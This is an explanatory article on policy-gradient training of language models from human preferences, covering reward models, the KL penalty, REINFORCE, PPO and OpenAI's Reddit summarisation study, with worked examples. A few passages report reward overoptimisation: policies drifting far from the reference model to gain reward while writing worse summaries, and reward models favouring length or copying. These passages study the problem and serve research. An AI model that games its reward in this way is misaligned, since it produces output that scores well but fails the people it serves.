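# Policy-gradient methods for aligning language models with human preferences

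## How a language model is trained on preferences with policy gradients

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what comes before it. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict documents, mostly from the internet. After this stage it can write fluent prose, but it may well answer a question with more questions, so developers train it further. It is hard to write rules for what makes a summary good or a tone helpful, so developers often train for such qualities with human preferences. People compare texts the model has written and pick the better one.

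Policy-gradient methods use those choices to change the model. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The method took roughly its present form for language models at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. The style tasks took only 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

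### Prompts, completions and preference pairs

The text a user supplies is the prompt, written x. The whole text the model writes in answer is the completion, y. Both consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words: "learning" might be one token, or it might be "learn" followed by "-ing". The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a completion is a product:

π_θ(y | x) = product over t of π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

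Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The policy here is the language model being trained, viewed as this distribution over completions.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers by minimising −log π_θ(y | x). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The human-written answer is a polite apology with a new deadline. A preference pair for the same prompt contains that answer and a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

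Preference comparisons are collected because good demonstrations are expensive, and for tone or creativity no single answer is correct. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They show a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person chose the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record the reason for the choice. A model trained on such pairs has to learn from many of them which of these qualities people were choosing.

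The standard pipeline has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations gives a first policy. Developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model.
2. People compare completions sampled from that policy, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score completions in a way that agrees with their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its completions score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

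Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four completions, which got more information from each reading of a prompt. They had first tried asking for absolute scores, but people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently. The choices were also noisy. The researchers made some of these choices themselves, for cheerful continuations and for summaries of Reddit posts, and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on the first task and 46% on the second.

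### The Bradley–Terry model

Noisy choices call for a model of choice with noise in it. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each completion has a score r and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 between scores gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so once a completion is clearly better, improving it further barely changes how often it is chosen.

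The formula can be derived from a simple model of how a person chooses. Suppose the person perceives each completion's score plus a random error and picks the completion with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of picking A is exactly σ(r_A − r_B).

To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then minimise, over all the recorded pairs,

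loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred completion 1 point higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred completion 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is almost three times as large.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every completion to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ziegler and colleagues set it by convention, normalising the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's completions. Setting the variance also rescales the differences, so a difference of 1 is now one standard deviation of reward and no longer means a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring completion is preferred.

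The model also can't represent cyclic preferences. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this failure along with disagreement between annotators, which is probably the more common problem. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted difference between their scores is zero, the same as if every annotator were indifferent.

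The scores reflect what labellers choose, which can differ from what the developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models, trained without an SFT stage, copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but had no instruction to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They even preferred these summaries to human-written ones.

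### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the third stage has something to maximise. For prompts drawn from a dataset and completions drawn from the policy, the objective is

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E denotes an average. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over completions the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours texts that the reference finds unlikely. The number β sets its price. In practice developers often fold the penalty into the reward of each completion, and the policy trains on

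R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The penalty helps prevent overoptimisation, where the reward model's score rises while the text gets worse. This can happen because the reward model learned from completions close to the reference model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty also keeps the output varied. Without it, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring completion. In the 2019 style experiments, the penalty was part of the task itself, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and staying close to the original model kept the text coherent and on topic.

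For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. Runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences from the original model, so for the style tasks they set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per step to reach it. The target for cheerful text was 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Over their 24-token continuations, this makes the average token about one and a half times as probable under the trained policy as under the original model.

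Some developers omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many developers switch it off when training models to reason. A program can often check the answers in that kind of training, so there is less reason to worry about using a learned reward model outside its range.

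For any reward function one can write down the policy that maximises this objective:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all completions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π_opt / π_ref) + β log Z. Put that into the objective for one prompt, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

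J = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt)

The first part does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π_θ equals π_opt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model writes each half the time. At β = 0.5 their weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, so the optimal policy writes A with probability 3.69 / 4.19, or 88%. At β = 0.1 the exponent for A is 10 instead of 2, and A gets 99.995%. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 still writes B 12% of the time because the penalty for always writing A outweighs the extra reward. Always writing A gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35, for an objective of 0.65, while the 88% policy has an expected reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for an objective of 0.72.

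The optimum also depends on how often the reference model writes A. If it did so only 1% of the time, the optimal policy would write A about 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. A smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from the reference model.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for real text, because Z(x) sums over every possible output. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 75-token summary has more than 10^352 possible forms. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method without reinforcement learning, uses the formula so that Z cancels. Policy-gradient methods use samples to move towards the optimum in small steps, and they may not reach it. In a test with a known reward and a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward at various distances from the reference. After 2 million continuations, their policy's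 reward was still significantly below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why the reward cannot be differentiated through the text

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, in which software computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts every parameter to reduce it. Since the policy and the reward model are both neural networks, it would be natural to join them end to end and differentiate the reward model's score with respect to the policy's parameters.

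Sampling the text breaks the chain of derivatives from the model's parameters to the reward. To pick A or B with equal probability, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.5. Suppose it draws 0.3 and picks A. If a small change to a parameter raises the probability of A, and so the threshold, to 0.51, the same draw still gives A and the reward is still 1. The derivative of the reward with respect to the parameter is therefore zero for this sample. The text changes only when the threshold falls to 0.3, where it jumps from A to B.

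The expected reward is a smooth function of the parameters. In the two-completion case, it is the probability of A. However, because language is discrete, the gradient can't be computed by differentiating through a sampled completion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls the objective itself "not differentiable" for this reason, which is a little imprecise.

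With continuous quantities, derivatives can often pass through the sampling step. For example, a draw from a bell curve equals the mean plus some noise, so moving the mean moves the draw by the same amount. Statisticians call this the pathwise derivative. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) reports that this derivative, where it exists, typically gives a much less noisy estimate than the alternative. The paper also describes the Gumbel-softmax, a popular workaround for discrete choices. This method replaces the chosen token with a weighted blend of tokens, through which derivatives can flow. However, the reward model then scores a blend that no reader would ever see.

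Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) presents *Frost Training*, which uses the reward's derivative only to suggest changes to individual tokens. The method then scores the edited text exactly and uses those scores in the update. An error in the derivative therefore affects which texts the method tries, but not their rewards.

### The policy gradient

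The standard answer avoids the path altogether. It leaves each sampled text and its reward as they are, and asks how the probability of that text depends on the parameters. Write the expected reward for one prompt as a sum over completions, leaving the KL penalty aside for now:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient (the list of derivatives, one for each parameter, written ∇) is

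∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y | x)

This is correct and useless, because the sum still runs over every possible text. To estimate it from samples one needs an average weighted by π_θ, and that factor has disappeared. The log-derivative trick brings it back. By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting,

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

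The right-hand side is an average over completions sampled from the policy. We can estimate it by sampling some completions, scoring each one, multiplying each score by the gradient of that completion's log-probability, and taking the mean. This doesn't require differentiating r, so the score could come from a reward model, a person or a program that runs tests, as long as it is a number. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general conditions under which this works. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, but the reward can be discontinuous.

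A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. Ordinary training software already computes these gradients. Programmers give the software a stand-in loss equal to minus the reward times the log-probability of the sampled text, with the reward held constant. The gradient of this loss is minus the estimate above, so minimising the loss raises the expected reward.

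The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, stated it for small networks of random units and proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward. He also covered networks that act for several steps and receive one reward at the end, as a language model does when the reward model scores its finished text. In the plain method, every token in a completion shares that one score. If a summary with four good sentences and one false one scores well, the update makes the false sentence more likely too. Over many samples this error tends to average out, since false sentences should appear more often in summaries that score badly.

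The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off, so it has to be averaged over multiple samples. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and every token in a completion is a sampled variable.

### Baselines, advantages and one REINFORCE update

The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from each reward:

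∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

This leaves the expected gradient as it was. The part that b contributes is b times E[∇log π_θ], and

E[ ∇log π_θ(y | x) ] = Σ_y π_θ · ∇log π_θ = Σ_y ∇π_θ = ∇ Σ_y π_θ = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible completions of a prompt add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as long as b is the same for every completion of that prompt. It can be lower for harder prompts. The natural choice is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. The difference r − b is then the advantage, which measures how much better the completion did than the policy usually does on that prompt. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

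With the KL penalty included, the reward R contains log π_θ, which depends on the parameters, so the gradient has an additional term, −β · E[∇log π_θ]. This term is zero by the same identity, so one can treat R as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

In the earlier example, completions A and B have rewards 1 and 0. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and generates A with probability p = σ(θ). Training starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5 and the policy matches the reference. At this point, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B, and the true gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

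| Sampled text | Estimate with no baseline | Estimate with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 1) | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| B (reward 0) | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a baseline, the policy learns from either response, whereas without one it learns only from A. Sampling A makes A more likely because its reward is above the baseline, and sampling B also makes A more likely because B's reward is below it. In both cases, a step of size 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of A from 50% to 56%.

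A reward model fitted to comparisons could just as well add 100 to both rewards, because comparisons determine only the difference between them. With no baseline, sampling A then gives an estimate of 50.5 and sampling B gives −50. The average is still 0.25, but a policy that samples B takes a huge step towards B, the worse text. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 restores the estimate to 0.25 in both cases, so a correction of this kind is almost essential.

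The exact agreement between the two samples is particular to this example. Once A has reached 80%, a baseline equal to the expected reward of 0.8 gives 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B, which is noisier than using no baseline (0.2 and 0). A baseline of 0.2 would remove the noise. The expected reward is a good general choice and usually reduces the variance a great deal, but it is not always the best baseline. Williams observed in 1992 that his analysis offered no basis for choosing among baselines, and much of the difference between later algorithms is in how they estimate one.

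The first update could omit the penalty because the policy still equalled the reference, so the log-ratio was zero. The penalty affects every update after that. With β = 0.5 and θ = 0.25, the penalised reward of A falls to 0.94 and that of B rises to 0.07, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.875. In general the gap is 1 − βθ, and the expected gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − βθ). Training keeps raising θ until the gap closes at θ = 1/β = 2, where the probability of A is σ(2), or 88%. The policy thus reaches the same optimum as the closed formula by generating one completion at a time.

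## Summarising Reddit posts: the reward model and PPO

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied this kind of training to summaries of Reddit posts. They used larger models than Ziegler and colleagues had a year earlier, and managed the labelling more carefully. Their models were in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those the posters had written themselves. The models are small compared with current ones, but it became standard to train a reward model that outputs a single number, then train a policy against it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

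PPO is a policy-gradient method that adds to REINFORCE a second trained network, which estimates a baseline at every token, and a modified objective, which limits how much the policy can gain by changing on any one batch of text.

### The posts and the labellers

Reddit users often end a long post with a sentence or two marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Webis (2017), a German research group, collected about 4 million posts with such summaries, written between 2006 and 2016. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts about subjects such as suicide and any post over 512 tokens. They used the remaining 287,790 posts as prompts for reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning they also needed decent summaries, so they kept only posts whose summary had between 24 and 48 tokens. This final dataset has 123,169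 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

Most summarisation research at the time used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The team avoided training on these because copying the first three sentences of an article already makes a very good summary. Their labellers even preferred the copied sentences to the human-written reference summaries.

Ziegler's models had learned to copy because labellers rewarded copying, so Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into choosing, training and managing labellers. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early recruits, then wrote instructions. They hired more people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. During paid training, recruits sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked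 fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room and later dismissed the weakest.

Before reading a post, a labeller wrote down how they interpreted each summary. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already read the post. They then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

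The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, retraining the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. The summaries came from Reddit users, supervised models and policies trained using earlier reward models, so the final reward model's training data included some text produced by such policies.

Labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the rates were 77% and 73% respectively, compared with 50% for random choice. Over the whole training set, labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier reported lower agreement, but for choices among four texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

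The remaining disagreement seems to come mostly from the difficulty of the task. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team collected only one label for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model worse, and including even low-confidence labels worked better than leaving them out.

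### The reward model

The reward model began as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer, the "scalar head", that produces a single number. The team trained it on one pass through the comparisons, using the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss. The result depended on the data order and the new layer's random starting weights, so they trained three to ten versions and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

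In practice the layer outputs a number at every token, and the software keeps only the one at the end-of-text marker. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole pipeline with open models and examined the discarded numbers. In one summary the outputs began at −4.87 and reached 0.65 at the end marker. In every summary they inspected, the earlier numbers were almost always negative. The loss uses only the last number, so the earlier ones have no meaning as scores.

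Stiennon and colleagues then shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Unlike the 2019 normalisation, this shift does not change the differences between scores, so a summary that scores 1 should beat a reference summary that scores 0 about 73% of the time.

The team trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see what limits accuracy. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size by about 1.8. If that trend held, gaining five more points from data alone would take more than twenty times as many comparisons. The 6.7B model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human labeller, which leaves little room for improvement on labels this noisy.

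Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with size. On average, their models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters predicted 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out choices. Accuracy varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 77%.

Accuracy on random pairs doesn't show what the reward model has learned, so Stiennon and colleagues also ran more targeted tests. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other labellers to choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. People preferred the edited version 86% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 84% of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. This test is demanding because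 the swap leaves most of the words unchanged.

The reward model sometimes preferred the worse summary. One labeller corrected a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, changing the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of a good phone. The score fell by 0.64, meaning the model predicted a 65% chance that people would prefer the uncorrected text. The team also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. The 1.3B model scored the summary with the added question higher about two thirds of the time. Advice posts make up much of the training data, so the model had probably learned that good summaries often end this way. The 6.7B model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

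The 6.7B reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit made a summary longer, the model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, which matched the rate at which people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 66% of the time. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, including 63% for the model on shortening edits. Training on these scores could therefore make a policy's summaries longer than people want.

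### A reward for every token

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO with each token as a separate action, whereas plain REINFORCE gives every token the same reward. The policy chooses each token based on the state, which is the post plus the summary written so far. The episode ends when the policy outputs the end marker.

The reward model still scores only finished summaries. The KL penalty, however, splits naturally into one part per token, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward for token t is therefore

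R_t = −β · log( π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ), plus r(x, y) if y_t is the last token

where π is the policy that wrote the summary. Added up over the summary, these rewards give exactly the penalised reward R(x, y) for the whole completion.

For example, a summary might have three tokens, "Need", "advice" and the end marker, and a score of 1. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. If the policy was twice as likely as the reference model to write "Need", equally likely to write "advice", and three quarters as likely to stop there, the first token's reward is −0.05 × log 2 ≈ −0.03 and the second's is 0. The end marker receives the score of 1 plus a bonus of −0.05 × log 0.75 ≈ 0.01, which is positive because the log of a ratio below 1 is negative. The total reward is about 0.98.

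A summary cut off at the length limit has no end marker, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the limit.

### The value network and generalised advantage estimation

Nearly all of the reward arrives at the end of the summary, so PPO uses a value network, also called the critic, to help determine which tokens contributed to it. At every point in the summary, the value network predicts the total reward still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and an estimate of the reward that actually followed.

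Stiennon and colleagues used a value network the same size as the policy and initialised it with the reward model's parameters, so it could evaluate summaries from the start of training. Ziegler and colleagues had used a single network for the policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs and found that separate networks reached clearly higher reward. They explain that when the parameters are shared, early updates to the value predictions can damage the language model's existing abilities. Separate networks take more memory, since training involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network.

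With a value V(s_t) before each token, one can ask whether the token left things better or worse than predicted. The temporal-difference residual measures this:

δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

δ_t is the reward just received plus the value network's new prediction, minus its old prediction. It would be an unbiased estimate of the token's advantage if the value network were exactly right, but a real value network makes errors, which directly affect the estimate.

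The alternative is to wait and use the rewards that actually followed, minus V(s_t). This is right on average however bad the value network is, but it is noisy, because it includes the luck of every later token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two in a weighted sum:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

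With λ = 0, only the token's own residual counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum is the reward still to come minus V(s_t). Values in between trade bias against noise. The original formula also has a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1, as nearly everyone does for language models. Lambert explains that the score is for the whole text, and there is no principled reason to give earlier tokens less credit for it.

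For the three-token summary, suppose the value network predicts 0.50 at the start, 0.80 after "Need" and 0.70 after "advice". No reward comes after the end marker, so the value after it is 0.

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | δ | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| advice | 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| end marker | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

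The value network's prediction fell after "advice", so the token's residual is negative. Its advantage is still positive at λ = 0.95, because the summary then scored higher than the network had predicted and "advice" receives most of the credit for the difference.

Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so the weights on later residuals shrink quickly over a longer text. In a 40-token summary, the residual at the last token enters the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^39, or 14%. The training signal for early tokens therefore reflects the final score largely through the value network's predictions. According to the 2015 paper, bias is more dangerous than noise, because more samples will average out noise but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however much data there is. That paper's experiments were on simulated robots learning to run and stand up.

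### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

Generating and scoring a batch of summaries is expensive, and REINFORCE uses each batch for a single step. PPO takes several. Stiennon and colleagues went through every batch four times. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

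Here π_old is the version of the policy that generated the batch. It changes with every new batch, while the reference model in the KL penalty stays frozen.

Without clipping, the objective is the average of ρ_t · A_t, so a token counts double if the policy has become twice as likely to write it. At the first step every ratio ρ_t is 1, so the gradient is the average of A_t · ∇log π_θ, which is the ordinary policy gradient. Huang and colleagues point out that every ratio starts at 1 only if dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, is off. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time.

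The trouble comes in later steps. When a token has a positive advantage, the objective keeps growing as the ratio grows, so the optimiser can go on raising that token's probability on the strength of one noisy estimate. The correction also gets worse as the policy moves, because it adjusts for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates". An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization, prevented them with an explicit limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but this made each update complicated to compute. PPO replaces the limit with a change to the objective:

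L = average over tokens of min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged inside the range and otherwise sets it to the nearest endpoint. The range is 0.8 to 1.2 with ε = 0.2, the usual choice.

Suppose a token had probability 0.30 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is +1. As training raises the probability, the objective increases until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. At 0.45, the ratio and the unclipped term are both 1.5, but the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. The minimum stays at 1.2 for any higher probability, so the gradient for this token is zero.

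If the advantage is −1, training lowers the token's probability until it reaches 0.24, a ratio of 0.8. At 0.15, the ratio is 0.5, the unclipped term is −0.5 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, which again stays constant as the probability falls further, so training stops lowering the probability.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. The policy's parameters affect all tokens at once, so an update meant for other tokens might raise this bad token's probability from 0.30 to 0.45. Clipping alone would give an objective of −1.2 with no gradient, and the error would stay. The unclipped term is −1.5, which is smaller, so the minimum selects it and training pushes the probability back down. Similarly, a good token whose probability has fallen to 0.15 has an objective of 0.5 and a gradient that raises the probability again.

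*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to move the policy but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence. Clipping is often described as a limit on how far the policy can move, which is therefore too strong. One large step can push a token's ratio past the clipping boundary, and so can updates for other tokens. Clipping also starts afresh with each batch, so a token whose probability rises by 20% on each of ten successive batches ends up about six times as likely, and only the KL penalty discourages that.

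The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks, on which Schulman and colleagues compared objectives using policies with two hidden layers of 64 units each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty between the old and new policies averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task on which the trained policy scored far below the random one. Language models, by contrast, start from a policy that already writes well, so it was unclear whether they needed the same protection. Later researchers dropped several of PPO's parts.

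Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million episodes of one summary each, in batches of 512 for the smaller model and 256 for the larger. The 6.7B policy ended with a KL divergence of 14 nats from the supervised model, so at β = 0.05 the KL penalty lowered the reward by an average of 0.7 points per summary.

### What people thought of the summaries

In the main test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3B model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the 6.7B model trained on human feedback was about 70%.

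One post in the paper comes from a 20-year-old man who is nervous about a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach date and asks what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous and excited. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on all of them. The largest gain was in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. Labellers gave an overall score of 7 to 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

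The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. To separate the effect of length from other differences between the models, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary a person will choose from the models' identities and the log of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the expected preference at equal lengths. With this adjustment, people's preference for the 6.7B feedback model's summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 points, to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at this size. These estimates assume that length affects preferences in the same simple way for every model.

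Copying was the main fault of the 2019 models, but it did not recur. The 6.7B feedback model's summaries shared slightly fewer word pairs with the original posts than the supervised model's did (46% against 49%).

Huang and colleagues' reproduction, which used GPT-3.5 instead of people as the judge, supports the main result. GPT-3.5 chose the summaries from their best 6.9B model over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and PPO models beat supervised models at every summary length. The PPO models' win rate also rose with length, possibly because longer summaries were better or because GPT-3.5 is biased towards them.

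The smallest models were less reliable. In two of the 1B runs, the policies moved 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and reached a higher penalised reward than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar decline when they trained too hard against an early reward model. PPO did increase the objective in these runs, so the fault was in the reward.

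### News articles and the failure of ROUGE

Two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, so the models might have learned little about summarising in general. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues ran them on CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, and labellers rated the overall quality of the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
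|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that it had learned more than how to summarise Reddit posts. The table also shows how weak this benchmark was, because the human-written references ranked below three sentences copied from the article. To find out why, the researchers checked 20 cases where the gap was especially large. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. Ten of the references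 contained information that was not in the article.

ROUGE, then the usual automatic measure of summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with those same human-written references. It takes little compute and needs no labellers, but two good summaries of the same post may share few words, and a summary that swaps the roles of two people shares nearly all its words with a correct one.

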